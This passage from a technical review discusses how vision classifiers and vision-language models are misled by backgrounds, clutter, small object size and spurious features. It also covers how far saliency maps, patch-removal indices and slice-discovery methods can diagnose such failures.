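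ViT-B/16 with OpenAI's training data lost an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs. Losses varied widely between classes, as in the tests with noise, from almost nothing to more than 50 points. The loss includes any damage that Emu2 did while redrawing the object, and the paper reports no control edit, such as redrawing each photograph in its own setting. Background-driven errors made up 15.6% of ViT-B/16's errors, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal, so the new settings seem to mislead it more often. In most of the models, though, confusion between similar classes was two to three times as common as background-driven errors.

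*Concept Regions Matter* concludes that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. The DataComp models fit this claim, but OpenAI's don't. The background drives a slightly smaller share of errors in OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which uses patches 32 pixels wide, than in its ViT-B/16, which uses patches 16 pixels wide. An effect of model size is also hard to see, since OpenAI's small and large models make background-driven errors on the same share of pictures. When the researchers shrank the object, the background-driven share of errors roughly doubled for most models.

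### Spurious correlations in vision-language models

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for similar failures in models that answer questions about pictures. They began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o suggested that a spurious feature explained 1,717 of the errors, and people agreed in 194 cases. One picture shows a person holding an umbrella in sunshine, and the model answers that it is raining.

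For each of the 194 cases, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept a case only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower when the feature was present. This left 124 kinds of spurious correlation, or about 1% of the errors they started with. The true share is probably higher, since each filter could reject real cases.

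| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models tested, none newer than the first half of 2025, did worse than guessing on the original pictures. These pictures were selected because GPT-4o had already failed on them, so its 17.3% score mostly reflects answers that vary from one run to the next. The other models' low scores are more informative, because they show that models from different companies tend to be misled by the same features.

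Only some of these features are background scenery. A third of the cases involve things that often appear together, such as ski poles and skiing, and slightly more than a third involve a conspicuous figure that draws the model away from the subject of the question. Telling GPT-4o to first describe possible misleading features and then disregard them raised its score on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its score on ordinary questions by only two points.

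### Misleading backgrounds and unfamiliar ones

A classifier may fail to recognize a cow on a beach because it associates sand with camels, or because its training pictures included nothing like this beach and the grass that usually helps it identify cows is missing. The first problem calls for training pictures that break the link between sand and camels, and the second for a wider variety of scenes. Most of the tests above mix the two problems. For instance, classifiers associate COVAR's kitchens with refrigerators, but a kitchen is also an unusual place for a swan.

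In a small study, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) put black silhouettes of handwritten digits on small photographs. Each digit had its own set of N photographs, so a network could learn to name the digit from the photograph alone. One of the two main tests used the same photographs but shuffled the sets among the digits, so a 3 might appear on a photograph that had always appeared with a 7 in training. The other test used new photographs. A network trained and tested on digits without any background scored about 94%, so the silhouettes were readable.

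With four photographs per digit, a small CNN scored 37.5% on the shuffled backgrounds and 45.7% on the new ones. A group of eight such networks that averaged their answers scored 42.1% and 67.6%. In this toy setting, a familiar but misleading background did more harm than an unfamiliar one. Hidayat warns that the test with new photographs makes two changes at once, removing the shortcut and introducing scenes that were not in the training data.

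Another advantage of the shuffled test is that every background belongs to a known class, so Hidayat could count how often the network answered with the background's digit. This is called the background-follow rate. With eight photographs per digit, it was 26.9% for single networks and 16.3% for groups of eight. But the groups' error rate was only 11.6%, and an answer that follows a wrong background is always an error, so some of the shuffled backgrounds must still have belonged to the right digit. Future versions of the test should leave such pictures out, because they raise the follow rate above zero even for a network that ignores the background.

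ImageNet-9 results hint at how much an unfamiliar background lowers accuracy by itself. One network was trained on Mixed-Rand pictures, in which the background is unrelated to the class. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five versions that contain the object, including one with a plain black background, which it had not seen in training. The unfamiliar background therefore had little effect on this network's accuracy, although plain black is about as easy as an unfamiliar background can be.

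Testers can easily combine the two designs for photographs. They paste the same cut-out cow into a second meadow, a desert and a scene associated with none of the classes, such as an empty warehouse. If the classifier gets the meadow and the warehouse right but calls the cow in the desert a camel, the desert background caused the error. If it also gets the warehouse image wrong, and its answers are unrelated to warehouses, it either relied on the grass or could not handle the new scene.

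### When is it a fault to use the background?

People use backgrounds too. Xiao and colleagues point out that the surroundings may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. A brown smudge in a meadow is more likely to be a cow than a camel, so a classifier that ignored the background would lose useful evidence. Training on Mixed-Rand made the network less dependent on backgrounds but also less accurate on ordinary photographs.

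A simple calculation shows when the evidence is good. If the animal's appearance and the background are independent of each other once the class is known, then

odds of cow to camel = prior odds × evidence from the animal × evidence from the background

Suppose cows and camels are equally common, a blurred animal looks ten times more like a cow, and sand is twenty times as common behind camels as behind cows. The odds of cow to camel are 1 × 10 × 1/20, or 1 to 2, so the best answer is "camel", and it will be right two times out of three. Now suppose people use the classifier on a coast where sand is equally common behind both animals. The background factor should now be 1, so the best answer is "cow" at ten to one. Giving sand so much weight was correct for the training photographs, and it is wrong on the coast only because the link between sand and camels doesn't hold there. Test images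 from the same source as the training images can't reveal this problem, because the link holds in them too.

The calculation also points to a fault that doesn't depend on where the classifier is used. When the animal is sharp and close, its appearance should favour "cow" by thousands to one, and no reasonable factor for sand could reverse that. A classifier that still answers "camel" is giving the background too much weight or using too little of the information in the animal's appearance. Xiao and colleagues make a similar argument about ImageNet, where most objects are easy for people to recognise, and conclude that the models appear to rely on backgrounds more than people do. This is plausible, but they did not test people on the same pictures, and some of the pasted objects have rough edges.

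Neuhaus and colleagues count reliance on a feature as a fault when the feature triggers a class with no object of that class present. This is a useful test, but an ImageNet classifier has to choose one of 1,000 classes, and for a photograph of an empty feeder there may be no correct choice. "Hummingbird" is then a sensible guess, and the error is being too confident in it. The network they used for their search gave "hummingbird" a probability of 78% to 94% on ten pictures of feeders with no hummingbird. This does little harm in a photo library, where a few empty feeders would be filed under "hummingbird". But if a camera were fixed on a feeder to count visiting birds, it would ruin the count, because the feeder is in every frame whether or not a bird is there.

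Training a model not to rely on misleading features can also make it less accurate on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-11B further on generated pictures with misleading features. Its accuracy on kinds of spurious correlation it had not seen rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 17 points. They suggest that models' normal performance depends partly on such shortcuts. Another possibility is that the model learned to avoid the obvious answer, which was always wrong in the pictures it trained on but is usually right elsewhere. Adding training pictures where the obvious answer is right, such as ones where an umbrella does indicate rain, would show which explanation is correct.

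## Does a busy scene harm recognition when it suggests no wrong class?

A crowded market square behind a cow doesn't suggest any other animal, but it could still make the cow harder to recognise. Leclerc and colleagues attributed some of ResNet-18's failures on their rendered mug to this kind of clutter, but their backgrounds also differed in lighting and in the classes they suggested. A better test would measure clutter and vary it without changing anything else.

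### Measuring clutter

Rosenholtz, Li and Nakano published code for two measures of clutter in *Feature Congestion and Subband Entropy measures of visual clutter* (2007). A third measure, edge density, takes only two lines of code.

| Measure | What it computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edge density | The share of pixels that lie on an edge | Variety of colour; whether the edges form a tidy pattern |
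| Feature congestion | How much colour, brightness and edge direction vary within each neighbourhood | How many separate things there are |
| Subband entropy | How unpredictable the picture is at each level of detail, from coarse to fine | Whether the detail means anything |

Feature congestion is based on the idea that a new item has trouble standing out in a scene that already contains many colours, brightnesses and directions. Entropy is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of values of kind i. H is 0 if all the values are the same and 2 bits if four values are equally common. *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025) points out that random noise therefore scores high although it means nothing to a person.

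Researchers developed these measures to predict how people judge or search a scene, so the measures may not predict a classifier's errors. They don't always match people's judgments either. In *Modeling visual clutter perception using proto-object segmentation* (2014), Yu, Samaras and Zelinsky had 15 students rank 90 photographs by clutter. Edge density matched the rankings better than feature congestion did, but the researchers had tuned the edge detector to these photographs, and feature congestion has no settings to tune. Counting objects worked worse than either. In *Visual clutter* (2026), Semizer, Gopu and Weiss found that the number of items, their arrangement and the surface they lie on all add to clutter, but that the measures and people's estimates each reflect only some of these.

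The position of the clutter matters too. In *Can Peripheral Representations Improve Clutter Metrics on Complex Scenes?*, Deza and Eckstein (2016) compared clutter scores with how often people detected a target while looking at a fixed point. The correlation with detection was −0.19 for ordinary feature congestion and −0.82 for a version that accounted for where people were looking. A classifier has no point of fixation, but its errors may still depend on whether the clutter is next to the object or far from it. Clutter around the object is therefore worth measuring separately from clutter in the rest of the scene. The object itself is worth leaving out of both measurements, because some objects, such as keyboards, have many edges even on a bare desk.

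### How clutter can change the answer

A ResNet-50 reduces a picture to a 7 × 7 grid of responses and averages them before computing the class scores, so one class's lead over another is an average over 49 positions.

Suppose a mug covers 12 of these positions, each of which favours "mug" over "bucket" by 8, and the rest is a blank wall that favours neither. "Mug" then leads by 12 × 8 / 49, or about 2. In a busy kitchen, the other 37 positions contain tiles, handles and jars, each of which may slightly favour some class. To reverse the result, they would have to favour "bucket" by an average of more than 96/37, or about 2.6. This is unlikely for any particular class, but an ImageNet classifier has 999 classes other than "mug", and it will be wrong if the kitchen happens to favour any one of them by enough.

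If the mug is half as wide and half as high, it covers only three positions, and the remaining 46 can reverse the result with an average of 24/46, or about 0.5. The same clutter is therefore much more likely to cause an error when the object is small.

This calculation treats the 49 responses as fixed, but each also depends on a wide area of the picture. Earlier layers may make errors more likely by mixing the mug with its surroundings, or they may learn to suppress the surroundings. A vision transformer can likewise learn to give some patches little weight.

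### Crowding experiments

In human vision, crowding means that people can recognise an object alone but not when other objects, called flankers, are close to it, even though they don't cover it. Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, looked for the same effect in small CNNs. They trained the networks to name single handwritten even digits, then placed one or two other characters beside the digit.

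Accuracy fell as the flankers moved closer, and two flankers did at least as much harm as one. Volokitin and colleagues attribute the effect of distance mainly to pooling, which merges neighbouring responses in a CNN into one. Odd digits, which were not among the possible answers, did slightly more harm than handwritten characters that weren't digits, so similarity to the target seems to matter. But letters in decorative fonts did more harm than odd digits, even though they look less like the targets. White pixels filled about 40% of the letter images and 20% of the digit images, and the letters had many more edges. This supports the idea that clutter can do harm without resembling a wrong class.

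Training with clutter helped only when the test clutter matched it. Networks trained with two flankers at a fixed distance recognized digits better with those flankers than without any. When the flankers were twice as far away, the networks did worse than on single digits.

If the reported sizes are right, shrinking these pictures for the ordinary CNNs left the digits less than four pixels wide. Some of the "crowding" could then be two characters blurring into one, which wouldn't happen to a mug that fills a quarter of a photograph.

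Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019), in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, repeated the idea with letters and three larger CNNs, including VGG-16 and the 121-layer DenseNet. Accuracy still improved with distance, but only mildly. Unlike in people, similar flankers did not reliably do more harm than dissimilar ones. Most of the strange results came from the flankers S and H, which were missing from the training images, so part of the problem was unfamiliarity. Some remained without those letters, and Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest averaging over several trained copies of a network to reduce them.

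### Depth

In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) tested whether deeper networks are better at separating an object from its surroundings. They cut out objects from 27 ImageNet classes and placed them on a white background, a typical scene or an untypical one. Seven ResNets with 6 to 152 layers classified the images, as did 38 people, who saw each image for 32 milliseconds.

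People recognized objects best on white backgrounds. The six-layer network did better with typical scenes than with white backgrounds, so it was evidently using the scene to identify the object. All the networks did worst with atypical scenes, but the background mattered less for deeper networks.

Seijdel and colleagues did not grade the scenes by how busy they were, but their results limit how much harm clutter could have done. Similar accuracy on white backgrounds and typical scenes doesn't prove that clutter is harmless, because a typical scene also adds helpful context, which may offset the clutter. An untypical scene adds clutter and misleading context. If both lower accuracy, the harm from clutter can't exceed the total drop in accuracy from white backgrounds to untypical scenes, which was small for the deepest networks. This limit may be too low, because a pure white background is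 itself unusual and may also have reduced accuracy.

Adding random noise to the untypical scenes made the networks more accurate. Noise raises the entropy of a background, so accuracy should have fallen if clutter, in the sense of high entropy, were the main problem. The recognisable content of the scenes apparently did more harm than the amount of detail.

Shallow networks also learned faster from cut-out objects than from whole photographs, but for deeper networks this advantage soon disappeared. The deeper networks have more weights as well as more layers, so the experiment can't show that depth itself is the cause. The objects were also large and central.

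### Vision-language models

Most recent tests of how clutter affects vision-language models use questions instead of class labels. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as the number of distracting objects rose. Distractors that conflicted with the target did the most harm, and those that agreed with it did little or none. As in Seijdel and colleagues' results with noise, meaning mattered more than quantity.

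*[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025) had models count magenta circles among other shapes. Large red circles lowered accuracy more than small red stars did, and adding more distractors lowered it further. But the models did better when the layout was clustered, contrary to the paper's prediction and to what crowding would suggest. Counting also allows an error that naming doesn't, since a model may include a red circle in the count.

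In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added distractor images beside the one that a question was about. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights lost accuracy even when they correctly identified the relevant image. In one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers traced part of the interference to connections in the middle layers that carried information from the distractors to the words of the question. Training the model to give the same answers with and without distractors raised its score with five distractors by an average of 16 points. Separate images may interfere differently from objects within a single scene, such as jars around a mug.

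### Small and off-centre objects

Busy photographs usually differ from plain ones in more than clutter. A photographer has to stand further back to fit a whole market square into the frame, so a cow in the square looks smaller and is often near the edge.

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) provides object outlines for 15 ImageNet classes with especially strong spurious features, including "ski", "hockey puck", "snorkel" and "space bar". The objects are much smaller and less central than those in RIVAL10. A small vision transformer, with only its last layer retrained on the 15 classes, labelled 96.8% of the photographs correctly. When a grey box covered the object, it still gave the original label to 80.5% of them and a ResNet-50 did so for 69.4%, compared with 6.7% expected from random guessing.

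Standard ImageNet preprocessing keeps only the centre of each photograph, which removes the object completely from some of these pictures. Those pictures can't test recognition of the object, so a tester should look at the cropped image before drawing conclusions from an error.

Small size probably isn't the whole explanation, because howler monkeys and baseball players are relatively large and central but still belong to the set. The researchers also chose the classes for their spurious features, so comparing them with RIVAL10 can't isolate the effect of size. A controlled experiment would have to vary the size of the same object.

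Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, did this with a dataset called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. They cut out a rectangle containing the object from each ImageNet photograph and used a program to fill the hole with plausible background. They then resized the rectangle and pasted it into the centre or top right corner of either its own background or one from another class. The table shows accuracy for a standard ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer trained first on captions and then on ImageNet.

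| Object's share of the picture, and position | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, other background | Transformer, own background | Transformer, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, centre | 65.9% | 46.6% | 71.3% | 46.4% |
| 25%, corner | 64.2% | 46.6% | 70.5% | 47.9% |
| 14%, centre | 56.5% | 28.4% | 63.7% | 28.6% |
| 14%, corner | 52.5% | 27.4% | 58.8% | 25.5% |
| 6%, centre | 38.6% | 8.7% | 44.8% | 7.2% |
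| 6%, corner | 32.5% | 7.0% | 39.4% | 5.6% |

Shrinking a central object from 25% to 6% of the picture lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 27 points on the object's own background and by 38 points on another. This widened the accuracy gap between the two backgrounds from 19 to 30 points. The transformer shows the same pattern, so both models rely more on the background when the object is small.

Fatima and colleagues draw the same conclusion about objects far from the centre, but the evidence is weaker. Moving the smallest objects into the corner lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on both backgrounds, and the difference between the backgrounds narrowed from 30 to 26 points. For a ResNet-50 with modern training, the difference widened from 32 to 38 points at the middle object size, which supports their claim. The effect of position seems to depend on the model and the training, while the effect of size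 appears throughout.

Small objects may also be hard because they contain less detail. This must be partly true, but a ResNet-50's accuracy on the smallest central objects with other backgrounds rose from 11.8% to 54.6% after further training on equal numbers of pictures from all 12 combinations of size, position and background. The objects therefore had enough detail for the model to classify many of the pictures it had previously got wrong. Part of the gain may come from practice with pasted rectangles.

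A second version of the dataset helps to separate the effect of busy backgrounds from that of misleading ones. It places objects from ten classes, nine of them dog breeds, on backgrounds that strongly suggest another class, such as backgrounds from pictures of snorkels and volleyballs. Replacing the background behind a large central object lowered the score of ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, by 38 points in this version and 12 points in the main one. The two versions use different objects, but the gap is large. The 12-point drop doesn't measure the effect of clutter alone, because the replacement also removes helpful context and may suggest a wrong class.

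### Changing only the clutter

In *Corner Cases*, shrinking the object lowered accuracy by 27 points even when the background matched the object's class. If a tester compares close-up mugs with mugs in crowded kitchens, the difference in size alone could produce a loss that large. The tester therefore has to keep the object's size and position the same in every picture.

The most direct method is to photograph a mug on a table with a fixed camera, first alone, then with, say, five other objects, then with twenty. The added objects should not cover the mug or cast shadows on it. With existing photographs, the tester can cut out the mug and paste it at the same size and position onto a plain grey background, a sparse scene and a busy one.

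The scenes must not suggest a wrong class. To check this, the tester runs the classifier on each scene without the mug and rejects any scene that it classifies with high confidence. This filter is rough because a weak suggestion may still matter once the mug is present. Using several busy scenes makes it less likely that one odd jar determines the result.

ImageNet-9 allows a partial version of this comparison. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with random backgrounds, and it did almost as well with ordinary backgrounds as with plain black ones. Clutter evidently does little harm to a network that has learned to ignore the background, at least when it has only nine broad classes to choose from.

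### When the "wrong" object is really there

A photograph of a busy kitchen may show a mug, a microwave and a plate, but ImageNet gives it only one label. If that label is "mug" and the classifier answers "microwave", the answer is ordinarily scored as an error. Clutter can therefore lower measured accuracy even if the classifier recognises every object in the photograph.

For some classes in Hard ImageNet, the scene almost unavoidably includes an object from another class. A picture of a space bar usually shows a computer keyboard, and a picture of a dog sled usually shows huskies. Keyboards and huskies have their own ImageNet classes. Hard-Spurious-ImageNet has a related problem because Fatima and colleagues removed only the labelled object from each background, leaving other objects behind. They used an object detector to check that ImageNet's rectangles enclose the labelled objects well,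 but this check doesn't identify what else is in the scene.

To separate such answers from recognition failures, a tester needs to know whether the classifier recognises the object alone and whether the thing it names in the full scene is there. To test recognition of the object alone, the tester covers everything except the mug with grey, keeping the mug the same size and in the same place. To check whether the named thing is there, a person looks at the full picture and says which items on a short list are in it. The list should include the label, the classifier's answer and a decoy that isn't in the picture, and the person shouldn't know which is which. If people often accept the decoys, their other judgments aren't reliable either.

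The table gives invented results for 200 kitchen photographs.

| Answer in the full kitchen | Mug recognised on grey | Mug not recognised on grey |
|---|---|---|
| "Mug" | 120 | 0 |
| Another object that is there | 40 | 10 |
| Something that is not there | 10 | 20 |

The classifier got 170 pictures right (85%) on grey and 120 (60%) in the kitchen. In 40 of the 50 pictures that account for the fall, it named something that was in the scene. Only the other ten, or five percentage points, are clear cases in which the kitchen turned a correct answer into a false one.

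Counting all 40 as successes would be too generous. A busy picture contains more objects that a classifier can correctly name, so one that answers "microwave" may still have failed to recognise the mug. Covering the microwave helps to check this. If the answer changes to "mug", the two objects were competing for a single label. If it changes to "bucket" and there is no bucket, the classifier has failed to recognise the mug in that scene, although it could on a grey background. With a vision-language model, the tester can ask what is to the left of the microwave, as long as the wording is the same for the plain and busy pictures.

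## What can be learned from looking at individual failures?

Covering a microwave in the picture to see whether the classifier's answer changes to "mug" tests one explanation of one error. Most testers start with a page of misclassified pictures and no explanation. Such an error gallery is a good source of ideas, but turning one of them into a claim about the classifier takes several more steps.

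### From an error gallery to a claim

Suppose a classifier mislabels 40 of 200 photographs of mugs. The tester groups the errors, perhaps by the label the classifier gave, since mugs mistaken for buckets may share something that mugs mistaken for pill bottles lack. The tester then notices that 30 of the 40 misclassified photographs show the mug on a wooden table, and suspects that the wood causes the errors.

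The gallery can't support this suspicion, because it leaves out the 160 mugs that the classifier got right. Either of these invented test sets would produce the same gallery:

| Test set | Surface | Wrong | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wooden table | 30 | 120 | 20% |
| A | Anything else | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| B | Wooden table | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| B | Anything else | 10 | 130 | 7% |

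In set A, three quarters of the misclassified photographs show wooden tables because three quarters of all the photographs do. Errors are more common with wooden tables only in set B, and even there the wood may not be the cause. For example, the wooden tables might be in dim cafés, and the poor light might cause the errors.

To find out whether the wooden surface causes the errors, the tester photographs new mugs on a wooden board and on a tile, with the same light and camera position, and counts the answers that change. The mugs should be new because the gallery contains only pictures the classifier got wrong, some of them narrowly, and almost any change can correct a narrow error. If the tester replaced the wood only in those 30 pictures, the classifier would get some right whatever the new surface was. With new mugs, the tester can also count the answers that go from right to wrong.

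Leclerc and colleagues suspected that ResNet-18 was relying on coffee to recognise mugs, so they rendered the same mug with other liquids. With existing photographs, a tester can edit out an object the model may be relying on and measure the model's response, as in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2019).

Sorting all the predictions, right and wrong, is a better way to find possible faults in a classifier than sorting only the errors. *Concept Regions Matter* averages the predictions of CLIP-type models over all images with the same type of background. When the background contained railway tracks, the predictions strongly favoured "locomotive" and "bullet train", even if the labelled object had nothing to do with trains.

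### How Grad-CAM makes a saliency map

A saliency map seems to offer a quick way to examine an individual failure, because it marks the regions of the image that influenced the classifier's answer. One widely used method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues published in 2017.

The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 response maps. Each is a 7 × 7 grid that records where in the picture a certain learned pattern appears. To explain the answer "mug", Grad-CAM calculates how much the "mug" score would rise if the responses in map A_k rose slightly, and averages this over the 49 positions. The result is a weight a_k, which is high if the pattern counts strongly towards "mug". Grad-CAM then adds up the response maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

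saliency map = max(0, Σ a_k A_k)

A program enlarges the result to the size of the photograph and lays it on top as a heat map.

ResNet-50 averages the 49 positions before it computes the class scores, so each value in the map is what that position adds to the "mug" score. In networks with a different final stage, the values match these contributions less closely. Even in ResNet-50, the response at each position depends on a wide area of the picture, so a bright spot beside the mug may reflect the mug's edge. *Lost in Context* (2024) gives an example of the reverse, in which the map highlights a sofa although the lakeside setting influenced the prediction.

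The map also explains the score for only one class. A round shadow might raise the scores for "mug" and "bucket" equally, and would then be bright on the map without affecting which of the two the classifier chose. When the classifier makes an error, it helps to compare the map for the wrong class with the map for the right one.

### Is background saliency a fault?

To judge whether a classifier relies on the background, testers often calculate what share of a feature-importance map falls on the object. They assume that a low share indicates a faulty classifier. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with rendered German traffic signs in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*.

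They made training sets of 41,000 pictures in 82 classes. In some sets, each sign stood in its usual surroundings, such as the countryside for a wildlife warning. In the others, the surroundings were random, so they gave no information about the sign. The researchers trained three CNNs on each set and computed

pixel ratio = positive importance on the sign / positive importance in the whole picture

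The researchers used Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP blacks out many random combinations of squares and estimates each square's effect on the score. The table shows the average pixel ratios for networks trained on signs seen from the front.

| Network | Kernel SHAP, random surroundings | Kernel SHAP, usual surroundings | Grad-CAM, random surroundings | Grad-CAM, usual surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
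| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

As expected, training with the usual surroundings lowered the ratio in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM, including the sets with other camera angles. But the ConvNeXt-Small trained with random surroundings still had about a third of its Kernel SHAP importance outside the sign, even though its training data had no link between surroundings and class. The coarse squares don't explain this, because the ratio fell further when Sielemann and colleagues used smaller squares.

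One likely reason is that a network has to separate a sign from its surroundings to detect the sign's shape. When the researchers trained ConvNeXt-Small on triangular signs alone, so that the outline no longer helped to tell classes apart, the ratio for those signs rose from 0.58 to 0.66, a bigger change than the surroundings caused in that network. The smaller task had only 25 classes, which may also have contributed.

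The pixel ratio also depends on the attribution method. Grad-CAM shows ConvNeXt-Tiny concentrating far more on the sign than ConvNeXt-Small, while Kernel SHAP shows almost no difference between them. A pixel ratio of 0.6 therefore has no fixed meaning, and ratios are informative only when compared within one network design and one attribution method.

When the test pictures had the usual surroundings, the networks trained with those surroundings were consistently more accurate than the others. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that whether importance on the background is desirable depends on the classifier's purpose. The benefit is statistically clear but tiny, because the task is nearly solved. After full training with the usual surroundings, ConvNeXt-Small scored 99.89% on test pictures with the usual surroundings and 99.80% on those with random surroundings. A tester who saw that over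 a third of the importance lay outside the sign might have expected a much larger loss.

### Can a map reveal a feature that nobody suspects?

A tester who already suspects that a classifier relies on the background can change the background directly. Maps would be more valuable if they revealed problems the tester hadn't thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined whether they do.

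The researchers trained CNNs on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class. They called a model spurious if adding this signal to pictures of other classes switched more than 85% of its answers to the signal's class, and normal if it switched fewer than 10%. They therefore knew which models relied on the signal before looking at any maps.

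The test covered four methods that calculate an importance for each pixel, but did not include Grad-CAM. The table shows how closely the maps for tagged pictures matched an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
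|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps mark the tag whether or not the model relies on it, and on the dog photographs they look almost the same in both cases. None of the methods reliably revealed the problem with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

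If the tester doesn't know about the tag, the available pictures may not contain it. So Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of spurious and normal models on untagged pictures, and concluded that the maps didn't reveal the problem. By their own scale, the two models' maps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. But a tester usually has just one of the models, and its maps of untagged X-rays contain no sign of the tag.

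They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without explanations, the median rating for a model that relied on a spurious signal was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the participants knew about possible spurious signals. The only group to reject the model, with a median of 2, knew about the signals and used TCAV, which measures the influence of a concept the user names in advance.

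These experiments used ResNet-50 and a smaller CNN. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, is more positive. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown spurious features, and argues that some may be effective.

Saliency maps are especially doubtful for lighting tests. *Feature salience* (2026) trained classifiers to tell animals from vehicles on three kinds of data, including one in which lightness revealed the class and one in which it was balanced across classes. For all but one of the methods tested, the importance assigned to lightness seemed to depend mainly on pixel brightness rather than on what the classifier had learned.

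### Removing one patch at a time

A tester can also measure the importance of part of a picture by removing it and recording the change in the model's confidence. With a CNN, something has to fill the gap, and the filling may affect the answer. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows this with a picture of a spider in its web. The network classified the background positions as "spider web", but they switched to "garden spider" when the spider was covered. The same switch happened when the researchers put the cover on a version with the spider already painted out, so the cover's outline was probably part of the cause. This is only one picture, but it is a good reason to use a control in which the cover hides nothing of interest.

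A vision transformer avoids the problem because it can process a picture with some patches missing. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use this to measure reliance on the background, and Kang and colleagues published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2026. Their transformer cuts each picture into 196 patches, which it turns into lists of numbers called tokens. If ŷ is the model's confidence in the right class, and ŷ₋ₖ its confidence without patch k, the influence of the patch is

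Δ_k = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

The Maximum Token Spuriosity Index, or M-TSI, divides the largest influence outside the rectangle around the object by the largest influence inside it. For example, if removing the most influential patch of a mug lowers confidence by 0.10 and removing a patch of the table lowers it by 0.15, the M-TSI is 1.5. A companion index uses averages instead of maximums. The researchers interpret an index above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation.

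Researchers compared three transformers with the same design on ImageNet photographs. On pictures that all three classified correctly, the mean M-TSI was 0.64 for the model trained with labels, 0.35 for DINO, which learned without them, and 0.68 for a model trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. Since the design was the same, the training method evidently affects the score. By looking at pictures with high scores, the researchers also found some in which a watermark influenced the classification more than the object did.

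They scored correct predictions as well as errors, which avoids the main weakness of a gallery. They report that misclassified pictures generally have higher scores, but for the model trained with labels this depends on the size of the object. The last column of the table is a calculation of how often the most influential patch would lie outside the rectangle if influence were unrelated to position.

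| Patches in the rectangle | Mean M-TSI, all three models right | Mean M-TSI, at least one model wrong | Outside by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0.88 | 1.63 | at least 80% |
| 41–80 | 0.68 | 0.85 | at least 59% |
| 81–120 | 0.62 | 0.57 | at least 39% |
| 121–160 | 0.51 | 0.39 | at least 18% |

For the larger objects, the errors have lower scores than the correct predictions. Small objects have high scores in both columns, partly because the largest of 170 values outside the rectangle will often exceed the largest of 26 inside it, even for a model with no bias toward the background. Comparing two models' scores on the same pictures avoids this problem because the rectangles are the same.

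The index is also a poor guide to what caused an error, because it measures influence on the right class. If a patch of sand leads the model to call a cow a camel, removing the sand would raise the model's confidence in "cow", so the sand's influence is negative and can't produce a high score. And if a whole meadow supports the answer "cow", removing one patch of grass may change almost nothing, because the rest of the grass remains.

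Kang and colleagues examined several hundred high-scoring pictures and found causes other than misleading objects, including badly drawn rectangles and balls that filled only one patch. They acknowledge that they have not checked the index against known spurious correlations. Someone could do so using models like those Adebayo and colleagues trained with planted signals.

### Automatic searches for weak slices

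Looking through hundreds of pictures is slow, and people tend to notice what they expect. Slice discovery methods automatically search for groups of similar images that the classifier often gets wrong. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does this in three steps.

1. A CLIP-type model turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content have similar lists.
2. A clustering program groups pictures that are alike in content, in their correct label and in the classifier's answer. One group might contain skies without birds that the classifier labelled "bird".
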